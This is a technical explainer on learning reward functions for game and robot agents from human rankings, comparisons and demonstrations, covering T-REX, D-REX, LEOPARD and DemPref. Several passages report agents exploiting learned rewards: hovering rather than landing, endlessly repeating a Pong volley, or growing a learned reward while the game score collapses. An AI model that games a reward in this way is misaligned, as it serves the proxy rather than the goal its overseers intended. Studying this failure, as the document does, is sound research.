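The same paper introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which needs no human ranking. It uses behavioural cloning to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy play worse by adding random actions. At a noise level of 0.25, the copy takes a random action a quarter of the time, and at 1 it always does. D-REX ranks less noisy episodes higher and passes the ranked episodes to T-REX. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random play and that more noise means worse play.

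Brown, Goo and Niekum tested their method, D-REX, on seven Atari games and two simulated robots. For each game, they started from ten unranked episodes by a partly trained agent and generated 20 more at each of five noise levels. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It scored 95 in Breakout, compared with the best demonstration's 59, and 248 in Enduro, compared with 134. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

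The method still relied on some human judgement. In early trials, agents sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward for each moment they stayed alive. The researchers therefore added four episodes in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last.

The researchers also tested whether the learned reward was just a bonus for survival. It could have been, because both T-REX and D-REX convert the learned rewards for Atari into numbers between 0 and 1, so prolonging a game always increases the total reward. They trained agents using only a reward of 1 for every time step. In Q*bert these agents scored 17,074, about 20 times the best demonstration, compared with 22,544 for D-REX. These agents also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Breakout. In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong an episode by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1, while D-REX scored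 248 and 801. Beating the demonstrator is therefore better evidence of a good reward in Enduro than in Q*bert.

Ranking episodes by noise level discards how much they differ. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* proves that for three episodes, the ranking loss puts the middle return exactly halfway between the other two, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% lead to the same spacing as 0%, 50% and 100%. A user who ranks two nearly identical landings above a crash would get the same even spacing. The paper's method fits an S-shaped curve to how performance falls as noise increases, and trains the reward to match it. On three simulated robots, its rewards correlated at about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. It also taught a real robot a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the user's demonstrations, with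 40% more topspin.

D-REX also needs a copy that plays reasonably well. Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games of capture-the-flag in which a person directed two simulated boats with commands such as "attack" or "guard". The person won 47 of them. A policy that copied the person's choice of commands won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while one that copied the boats' steering won two. Even with the better copy, D-REX's reward did not clearly show when a team was doing better or worse, whereas the reward from the researchers' own method followed the score well. But they had not yet trained an agent on that reward, and the real boats they tested ran the copied policy.

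### A case where the ranking loss picks the wrong action

The theorem about beating the demonstrator requires an accurate reward, but a ranking does not always produce one. Kim and colleagues prove this with a case in which fitting a reward to the ranking goes as wrong as it can.

An agent makes a single choice among three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The true reward is 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others. The software looks for three rewards that are not negative and add up to 1. There are four demonstrators:

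- A perfect one always chooses a₁.
- Two middling ones choose a₁ 5% of the time and a₂ otherwise. (The proof only needs the first share to be small.)
- A bad one always chooses a₃.

The data contain three comparisons, in which the perfect demonstrator and each of the middling ones beat the bad one. All three agree with the true reward. The software scores each demonstrator by average reward and applies the usual ranking loss:

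| Reward for a₁, a₂, a₃ | Probability that a middling one beats the bad one | Probability that the perfect one beats the bad one | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0.512 | 0.731 | 1.650 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 1.422 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.721 | 0.500 | 1.347 |

The true reward has the highest loss of the three. Two of the comparisons depend almost entirely on a₂ and only one depends on a₁, so the software lowers the loss by moving reward from a₁ to a₂. Kim and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when a₂ gets all the reward. An agent trained on that reward always chooses a₂ and scores zero under the true reward. The learned reward gives the perfect demonstrator the same score as the bad one, a full point below the best available score, which is the largest error possible on this scale.

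However, nobody compared the perfect demonstrator with the middling ones. A person ranking all four would have added those two comparisons. With them included, the loss is 2.30 for the true reward and 3.90 for the one that favours a₂, and the true reward becomes the best fit.

A complete ranking does not always help. If one episode is perfect, ten are middling and ten are bad, and the ranking omits comparisons between equals, it contains 100 comparisons between middling and bad episodes but only ten between the perfect episode and the middling ones. The best fit again gives everything to a₂. A user who plays many mediocre episodes and one excellent one would produce roughly this kind of ranking.

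The failure also depends on the limit on the rewards, which T-REX's network does not have. If the rewards can grow freely, the loss on a complete and consistent ranking gets close to 0 only when a₁ is worth more than a₂. In practice, the rewards cannot grow without end, because training stops after a set number of steps and D-REX's robot experiments penalised large network weights.

### Declaring how far each player is from perfect

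Kim and colleagues' method uses a declared upper bound on each demonstrator's shortfall rather than a ranking. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

In the three-action case, the perfect demonstrator's bound is 0, so any reward that survives must make a₁ at least as good as the other actions. This excludes the faulty reward. But a bound of 0 amounts to telling the software that this demonstrator's behaviour is the best possible, and the ranking method was never given that information.

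Even then, ties remain possible, because a reward of 0.5 for both a₁ and a₂ satisfies all the bounds. Among the rewards that satisfy the bounds, the method selects the one that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a poor baseline, such as random choice. In this example it would select that tie, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a₁. The researchers suggest adding comparisons with a minimum margin where available, which would break the tie.

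The method is more useful when no demonstrator is perfect and each knows something different, as when two people are good at different parts of a game. In one experiment, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 hidden portals, and each knew how to use only one. The shortfall of the truly best route under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. A standard method that fits rewards by likelihood stayed at about 0.55. The researchers left out the ranking method, partly because it did worse and partly because it needs a strict order, which the experiment did not provide.

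A lay user would struggle to supply such a bound. After a rough landing in Lunar Lander, a player knows that she could have done better. But to say that she was at most 0.1 below the best possible return, she would need to know that return and the scale of the reward, which the tool is supposed to work out. If her number is too low, the software may discard the correct reward; if it is too high, the software can rule out very little, and a bound of 1 rules out nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, which would take a specialist.

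Kharyal and colleagues ask people to sort episodes into "bad", "neutral" and "good", which is much easier. Their method has formal guarantees, and in their tests on simulated robots it matched or beat existing methods that learn from ratings or comparisons.

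## How is the agent trained, and what does ranking its own attempts add?

A learned reward only scores situations, so the software has to turn the scores into a policy. In *online* training, the agent practises in the game and receives the learned reward instead of the game's own score, as T-REX's Atari agents did. In *offline* training, the software learns the policy from recordings without running the game.

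The user can rank a set of episodes once, before training starts, or keep judging the agent's own attempts while it learns. Kharyal and colleagues call these offline and online feedback. T-REX combines online training with offline feedback.

### Training from recorded play alone

Game studios have many recordings of people with very different skill levels playing their games, both in test sessions and after release. Researchers at Electronic Arts and the University of Florence designed *TROFI* to use such recordings. A person ranks some of the recorded episodes, and the software uses T-REX to fit a reward to the ranking. It then uses this reward to label every recorded step, including those in unranked episodes, and trains a policy on the labelled recordings.

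Training without practice carries a particular risk. The software learns a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in situation s. If nobody took that action in the recordings, the estimate is a guess, and a policy that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick guesses that are too high. An agent that practised would try the action and find out. TROFI's training algorithm, TD3+BC, therefore looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

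λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is now the action in the recording. The first term favours actions with a high estimated reward, and the second penalises departures from what the player did. The factor λ keeps the two in proportion, whatever the size of the rewards.

The researchers tested TROFI on 12 standard datasets of three simulated robots and on a navigation task in a 3D city. The robot scores are scaled so that an expert gets about 100. In the city, the agent has to ride a lift, cross a bridge between two buildings and shoot through a wall.

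| Training method | Simulated robots, average | 3D game |
|---|---|---|
| TROFI's learned reward | 84.8 | 34.5 |
| True reward | 82.7 | 34.4 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| The same reward at every step | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Random rewards | 25.0 | 17.5 |

The learned reward clearly helped the robots. The evidence from the 3D game is weak, because a constant reward did nearly as well as the learned one. The game recordings also came from an agent trained on a hand-written reward, not from players. On 12 other datasets with a simulated robot hand, training with either the learned or the true reward gave an average score of about 10, while plain copying averaged 59. The training algorithm probably caused the low scores, since even the true reward did not help.

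TROFI's lead over the true reward comes from using the best result for each dataset. The researchers tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the episodes, and the table shows whichever share did best on each dataset. With the same share throughout, the average is between 80.0 and 82.3, just below the true reward. Ranking 5% of the episodes (80.3) worked as well as ranking all of them (80.0). According to *TROFI*, 5% of the data for one robot is only ten episodes, which a person could easily rank.

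The researchers computed the rankings from the true reward instead of having a person rank the episodes. To imitate human error, they moved 20% of the ranked episodes to random positions. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on one robot dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the 3D game, where it was no better than copying.

On some datasets, agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward came from a ranking by the true one. On one set of recordings of a two-legged runner, the scores were 55.1 with the learned reward and 48.2 with the true one. The value function's estimates also followed the learned reward much more closely, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.14 for the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved the agent trained on it too. At least part of the advantage therefore came from a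 reward scale that was easier to learn from, rather than from better information about the task.

### How an agent exploits a reward fitted once

The penalty in TD3+BC keeps the agent close to the recordings. An agent that practises is not restricted in this way, so it reaches situations that none of the ranked episodes contained, and training steers it towards those where the learned reward is too high.

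In the earlier driving game, a reward for staying on the road fitted the user's ranking, but an agent trained on it would never finish. To rule out that reward, she needed to rank an episode spent entirely on the road (RRRR), which she might never have thought to play.

An agent trained on that reward plays it for her. She only has to watch the attempt and rank it below her own finished drive to give the software the comparison it lacked, even if she doesn't know what was wrong with the reward.

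### Christiano and colleagues' three-step loop

Akrour and colleagues had already asked an expert to rank a robot's own attempts, on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the idea to neural networks, Atari games and more complex simulated robots. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the learned reward.
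2. The software picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or says that she can't tell.
3. The software refits the reward to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.

The software trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The software asked often at first so that the early reward was usable, then less often, leaving some questions for behaviour that appeared late in training.

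The researchers also hid the ends of episodes from the agent. If an episode stops when a robot falls over, the agent can learn to stay upright just by prolonging the episode, without human judgement. For the robots, the researchers removed these endings and penalised falling instead. In Atari, the game restarted without any signal to the agent.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds per answer, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Across the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in Atari games, with 5,500 answers. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with the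 same algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. It landed upright each time. The two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and a car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

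DeepMind's summary, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), presents the method as a way for people with no technical experience to teach a goal, with the backflip as an example. But the researchers themselves gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. The contractors' results show that people without expertise in reinforcement learning can judge clips for tasks someone else has described, but not that they can choose a new behaviour and teach it to an agent.

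Christiano and colleagues also tested asking all the questions at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. T-REX's learned reward for Pong, also fitted once, had a similar fault.

### Starting from demonstrations

An untrained agent moves almost at random, so at first the user can only compare one bad attempt with another, and she cannot tell the software that both are bad. Kharyal and colleagues address this by collecting ratings. Their method starts with several grades for poor attempts and merges them into a single "low quality" grade once better attempts appear.

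Another solution is to begin with demonstrations, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent first learned to imitate the tester. A judge then compared clips of the agent's play, the software fitted a reward to those comparisons, and the agent practised using that reward. This cycle ran 500 times, with up to 6,800 comparisons in total. Most experiments used the game score instead of a judge to compare the clips.

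In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely scores by chance, the agent made no progress when trained on comparisons without demonstrations. Adding just 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved results significantly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same level. The tester recorded 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, whereas 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 per hour.

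Comparisons take little physical effort to make. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants rated the physical demand of answering them at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who corrected a robot by moving its arm rated that task at 31.7.

Poor demonstrations can make agents worse. This happened in Enduro, where the tester averaged 641 points, less than the agents scored without demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues also tried generating extra comparisons automatically, by ranking clips from the demonstrations above clips from the early agent. The extra comparisons helped in the three games where exploring was hardest. They made the agents worse in Breakout, because the tester never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall of bricks.

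The researchers then tested whether a finished reward could be reused by training a new agent from scratch on the reward from a successful run, without asking any more questions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did far worse than the original. Its total under the learned reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. The finished reward did not work significantly better in any game than one that the software was still refitting. A studio that kept a learned reward to retrain agents as a game changes from day to day, as *TROFI* suggests, would therefore need fresh judgements on the new agents' behaviour.

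The researchers found no lasting exploitation of the reward when the comparisons continued throughout training. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, so the judge could mark it down. Game scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

This correction requires a judge who objects to the exploit. In a smaller set of experiments, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and hitting an easy one after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. More comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed these rewards.

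### Treating demonstrations as rankings

Ibarz and colleagues used one rule to imitate the demonstrations and another to fit the comparisons. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as rankings. They describe training as a two-player game in which one player picks a reward that satisfies the rankings and the other picks a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. The game becomes a common form of inverse reinforcement learning if the only ranking is that the expert is better than the agent, and it becomes T-REX if the rankings come from a fixed set of ranked episodes.

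Microsoft's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* explains why demonstrations should be combined with rankings. Even unlimited demonstrations show only the best behaviour, so a robot cannot tell from them which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. In simulation, robots learned to open a door and to turn a pen in their fingers only when the researchers combined expert demonstration with rankings of ten other episodes. As in the other experiments, the rankings came from the true reward.

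### LEOPARD's single loss

A user of a ranking tool can provide good demonstrations, failed attempts, a ranking of all these attempts, and opinions about what the agent does next. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) combine all of this in one loss. They call their method LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations).

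LEOPARD places the good demonstrations above everything the agent has done, and the bad demonstrations below it. If the user has ranked the demonstrations within either group, the software adds that order too. Each comparison between two of the agent's clips forms a small ordering of its own. For every episode or clip E in an ordering, the model gives the probability that E beats everything ranked below it:

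P(E) = exp(βJ(E)) / (exp(βJ(E)) + Σ exp(βJ(E′))), summed over every E′ ranked below E

Here J is the return under the learned reward and β is the judge's reliability. With two items this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and with a complete ranking it is Plackett-Luce. The loss is

L = −Σ ln P(E) + S

where the sum covers every item in every ordering. The term S is the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. It discourages sudden jumps, which make a reward harder for the agent to learn from.

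The driving game shows the effect. The user labels A (RRRF) and B (RGRF) as good, with A better, and C (GGGR) as bad. The agent has produced D (RRRR), which LEOPARD automatically places between B and C. With β = 1 and S left out, three possible rewards compare as follows:

| Reward for road, grass, finish | Return of A | Return of B | Return of D | Return of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.66 |
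| 0, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1.33 |
| 0, −1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0.53 |

The road-only reward now fits badly, although nobody has judged the agent's attempt. Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ordering. Only the last reward in the table meets that condition. The total loss will rarely be that low with hundreds of comparisons, because each one adds to it.

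LEOPARD's automatic ordering assumes that demonstrations labelled good are better than anything the agent does, including its later attempts. That is reasonable if the demonstrator is an expert, but if she is a mediocre player, the software will still rank her clumsy landing above a smoother one by the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to outperform her. She could reduce this problem by labelling only her best episodes as good.

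### What mixing kinds of feedback gained

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on the two-legged runner (Half Cheetah), a four-legged robot (Ant), Lunar Lander, and Cliff Walking, in which the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each run alternated eight times between fitting the reward and training the agent. The scores are averages over up to 16 runs.

They compared it with two other methods that use both demonstrations and comparisons. The usual approach fits a reward to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then adjusts it with comparisons. Adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP) combines comparisons with a network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The table gives the best result for each of these across several training settings.

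| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations first, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
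| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

With the same feedback, LEOPARD clearly beat both alternatives in all four tasks. The researchers had chosen the amount of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well, which may favour it somewhat. They also left extreme failures out of the Cliff Walking averages, up to three of the 16 runs for LEOPARD and up to seven for the usual approach. The Lunar Lander scores cannot be compared with the 200 points that normally count as solving the game, because the researchers changed it to last exactly 250 steps.

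Mixing kinds of feedback had less consistent benefits. The researchers kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so for Half Cheetah they used 512 comparisons, eight demonstrations, or 256 comparisons with four demonstrations. Good demonstrations plus comparisons beat comparisons alone in every environment, but good demonstrations alone beat the mixture in Lunar Lander and Ant. In Half Cheetah, the mixture's lead over good demonstrations alone was small enough to be due to chance.

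Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones helped only in Cliff Walking. The bad demonstrations came from agents trained to get the lowest possible score, and such behaviour is easy to tell apart from a decent attempt. The software might learn more from a landing that nearly succeeds, so this result is no reason for a user to throw away her failed landings.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) adds further kinds of feedback, learning one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and presses of a stop button. Pressing stop shows that the behaviour has become unacceptable, but not what would have been better. The researchers criticise earlier methods for adding up separate losses with weights chosen by hand. Their method models how likely each kind of feedback would be under the same unknown reward, and estimates how uncertain that reward is in each situation. On their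 benchmarks, learning from several kinds of feedback together worked better than learning from one.

All the feedback in the LEOPARD experiments was synthetic. Agents trained on the true reward played the good demonstrations, and the true reward determined their ranking. For the comparisons, the software drew each answer at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true reward. The simulated judge therefore made exactly the kind of mistakes that LEOPARD's model assumes. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on learning from preferences also replaces people with a known reward, because of the cost. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors preferred hitting the ball to winning the point, which such a judge would never do.

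## What can a user do who cannot perform the task well?

The good demonstrations in these experiments came from an expert game tester or from agents trained on the true reward. A beginner at Lunar Lander may crash on every flight. She can still rank her crashes, but the software will learn only which crashes are gentler, because none of her episodes contains a landing. The agent's early attempts are no better, so comparing those may not help either.

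Two methods from 2019 are meant for users who cannot perform the task well. In the method by Rahtz and colleagues, the user builds easier controls and then uses them to demonstrate the task. In DemPref, a method for teaching robots, the user can give a clumsy demonstration and then answer comparison questions to show what they want.

### Building easier controls

Lunar Lander is hard to fly partly because the craft must tilt to move sideways, and a little too much tilt makes it unstable. Rahtz and colleagues designed an interface that replaces the engine keys with commands such as "fly left and stay level". Each command runs a small policy, or *skill*, which the agent learns before anyone demonstrates a landing. They intended the interface for non-technical users who want to build a policy from scratch.

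The user first watches videos of a lander that acts at random. When she sees something useful, such as the craft hovering level and almost still, she labels those frames as examples and other frames as counterexamples. The software looks up the game's observation for each frame and trains a neural network to estimate the probability that an observation shows the state she means. Each state needed about 400 labelled examples.

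The agent then trains with that probability as its reward. A situation that the network rates at 0.9 gives nine times the reward of one rated at 0.1, so the agent learns to reach the state and stay there. The user does not have to write a formula for "level and almost still".

Videos of random flight show only some of the states a landing requires, so the user trains skills in rounds. In the Lunar Lander test, the random videos supplied examples for two skills: slowing and levelling the craft, and dropping with the engines off. The craft sometimes drifted to one side when using the levelling skill. The researchers labelled frames of that drift and used them to train two more skills, flying steadily left and flying steadily right.

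### Demonstrating with previews

The user demonstrates a landing by choosing one skill at a time. Before each choice, the software runs each of the four skills for the same short period from the current position and shows her the outcomes. The flight then continues from the end of the preview she chose. She needs the previews because the skills make mistakes and the craft's movement in low gravity is hard to predict.

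The software also records each choice as a judgement that one preview was better than three others from the same position, so a flight with 30 choices would give 90 comparisons. It fits a reward to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, and the agent trains on this reward. Rahtz and colleagues had first tried behavioural cloning, but the resulting policies often performed much worse than the demonstrations. Combining cloning with the comparisons also did worse than using the comparisons alone.

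A user can use the finished policy as a skill in the next round. For example, they could teach a quadcopter basic movements, use those to demonstrate a loop, and keep the loop as a single command. In a maze, an agent that has learned to reach one point will sometimes wander a little beyond it, and the user can label the new place as the next goal. Rahtz and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and tested their method only on Lunar Lander.

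### The Lunar Lander results

Defining the four skills took about an hour, and the demonstrator then landed in the target zone in 80% of attempts. The researchers compared the resulting agents with agents trained in two other ways. In one, a person compared clips of the agent's practice, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. The other was DAgger, a form of imitation in which the demonstrator supplies the right action for situations the agent itself gets into.

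| Method | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and previews | 1 hour for the skills, 15 minutes for eight demonstrations | Over 90% successful landings |
| Comparisons of the agent's clips | 15 minutes | One successful run in three; the other two learned to hover |
| DAgger | 15 minutes | Landed, but often crashed or missed the target |

The comparison gives the new interface an advantage, because the hour spent on the skills was in addition to the 15 minutes that each method received. More time might not have helped the two hovering agents, though, because they never produced the kind of clip a judge would have needed to teach them that landing was better.

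The evidence is also limited to one game and three training runs, and the researchers did no study with outside users. Teaching four skills with 400 examples each took about 1,600 labelled frames. Somebody also had to work out that the craft should learn to stay level before moving sideways, and that it would need a way to switch its engines off. A person who has never trained an agent might not think of either.

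### Skills and previews on real robots

Robotics researchers now quite routinely base rewards on recognising success. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate image classifier for each of four assembly tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its slot. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

Newer systems need fewer examples. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes one that judges success from a written instruction and three videos. In tests where a real robot arm closed a drawer, picked up an apple and stacked a cube, the system could replace a person who pressed a key to mark each success. A rival system with the same inputs struggled to tell near misses from successes, and its robot did not improve reliably. But the three videos showed experts succeeding, so someone still had to be able to do the task well.

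Previews are harder to provide for a robot. A game can run four versions of the next second and discard three, but a real arm cannot undo knocking over a glass. Researchers therefore train models to predict the results of a robot's actions. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses such a model to preview several proposed actions and a second network to pick the best, which nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking at random. A person could in principle choose instead. The previews would have to show failures accurately, which is why *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) trained its predictor on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

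In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a robot with a trained policy does most of the work, and the user steers only when the robot goes wrong. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users each tried five times to insert bread into a toaster with the robot. They got about as far as experienced users did, and much further than the robot did alone. But they had to step in more often, because experienced users could see a failure coming and prevent it.

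Long tasks can also be taught in pieces. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025), the user marks the end of each step while guiding the robot. Later, the user can have the robot repeat the part it knows, then demonstrate only what follows. Of the 16 participants, 14 had never taught a robot by demonstration. One participant marked seven points but skipped three others. When later asked to repeat the opening steps, the robot strayed so far from the expected path that the participant had to reset it. Dividing the task well took skill, as it did with the lander.

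### Starting from a clumsy demonstration

DemPref does not require the user to divide up the task. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, applied it to a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. Users controlled the arm with a keyboard according to the paper, or a joystick according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab. A joystick can move in far fewer ways than the arm can, which makes the arm hard to steer. In the post, even a demonstration by someone with extensive experience of controlling robots is jerky and stops short of the goal.

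The method assumes that the return of an attempt A is a weighted sum of features Φ, here the average distance to the goal, the average height above the table and the average distance to the box:

J(A) = w₁Φ₁(A) + w₂Φ₂(A) + w₃Φ₃(A)

The software does not settle on one set of weights. It keeps a *belief*, which gives a probability to every possible set, and all sets start out equally likely. After a demonstration D, the belief becomes

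P(w | D) ∝ exp(β J(D))

where β says how skilled the software takes the demonstrator to be. Weights that give the demonstration a high return become more likely. When β is small, a demonstration shifts the belief only a little. After each comparison, the software multiplies the belief by the Bradley-Terry probability of the user's answer.

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, one for closeness to the goal and one for distance from the box. The user wants the arm to reach the goal, but she steers badly, staying far from the box and stopping short of the goal. Her demonstration scores 1 for closeness and 2 for distance from the box. With β = 1, the probability of the box reward rises from 0.5 to e² / (e¹ + e²) = 0.731, so the robot now favours the wrong reward.

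The robot then shows her two clips. The first scores 3 for closeness and 1 for distance from the box, and the second scores the reverse. Someone who cares about the goal would pick the first with probability 0.881, and someone who cares about the box would pick it with probability 0.119. She picks the first. The probability of the goal reward is now

(0.269 × 0.881) / (0.269 × 0.881 + 0.731 × 0.119) = 0.731

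One answer has reversed the belief, and a second answer like it would raise the probability to 0.953.

Comparisons can correct a demonstration partly because a user can compare any two attempts, whereas a perfect demonstration shows only that it is at least as good as other attempts from the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore leave less doubt than demonstrations about a weighted-sum reward.

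### How the robot chooses its questions

DemPref tries to choose the pair of clips for which the user's answer will eliminate as much of the current belief as possible, whichever clip they prefer. In practice, it tends to choose pairs for which both answers are about equally likely under that belief.

In simulation, with one demonstration and ten questions, the software learned the true weights about as accurately as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with the robot arm. With the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attributed to the lower quality of the demonstrations. Several poor demonstrations make the software assign higher probability to the wrong weights.

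The search for a good pair can also produce two useless clips, so Palan and colleagues tried keeping the user's demonstration as a third option. The user ranks all three, and the best one replaces the demonstration in the next round. In simulated Lunar Lander, the software learned as much from ten such rounds as from about 20 ordinary questions when the demonstration was poor, and about 15 when it was good. In a separate test, ranking three clips worked as well as picking a favourite from five.

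### The study with a real arm

Fifteen people, six of them with experience in robotics, trained the arm in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations, and the software used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 DemPref questions, without the third option. The researchers chose these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. The comparison therefore depended partly on how much worse real people were at steering the arm than the simulated user.

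A simulated arm then trained on each learned reward, and the participants watched the real arm make three attempts with each resulting policy. The researchers had moved the objects, so the arm could not simply repeat what it had seen. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both).

The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not even reach for the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one of the new layouts the box stood closer to the arm. The penalty for passing the box was therefore larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

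Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited more than 11 minutes in total for all 15. One person also found the questions hard to understand.

The study supports adding questions to a rough demonstration. It does not show that the demonstration helped, because nobody trained the arm with questions alone. The researchers also set the participants' goal and wrote the three features. A user who cared about something else, such as the arm's speed, could not have taught the arm that preference, however many questions they answered.

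### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues found a flaw in how DemPref chose its questions (*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, 2021). If the two clips in a question are identical, both answers are equally likely whatever the user wants, so the answer is useless. DemPref's selection rule still gives that question the highest possible score. Near-identical clips cause the same problem, for example when the user must choose whether a self-driving car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

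Their replacement measures the *information gain* of a question:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The second term is high when the user herself would find it hard to choose. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the goal reward and the box reward. Before it shows the two clips from the earlier example, its uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Given the user's reward, 0.53 bits of uncertainty would remain, so her answer is expected to provide 0.47 bits of information about that reward. If the two clips are identical, both terms are 1 bit and her answer provides no information.

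Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and on 12 people with the real arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from these questions.

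The same measure determines when the robot stops asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, with information-gain questions, asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them later. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. The difference was small in their simulations. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar benefit for methods that learn a policy, but it relies on expert demonstrations.

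In the example with the box, the user's first answer had to correct what the software had wrongly learned from her own demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes software that tries to prevent this. It looks for features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently and resets its estimates for those, while keeping what it learned about the others. A language model classifies some features as irrelevant to the task, and their weights stay near zero. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the reset improved performance by 13.0% on average after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two features.

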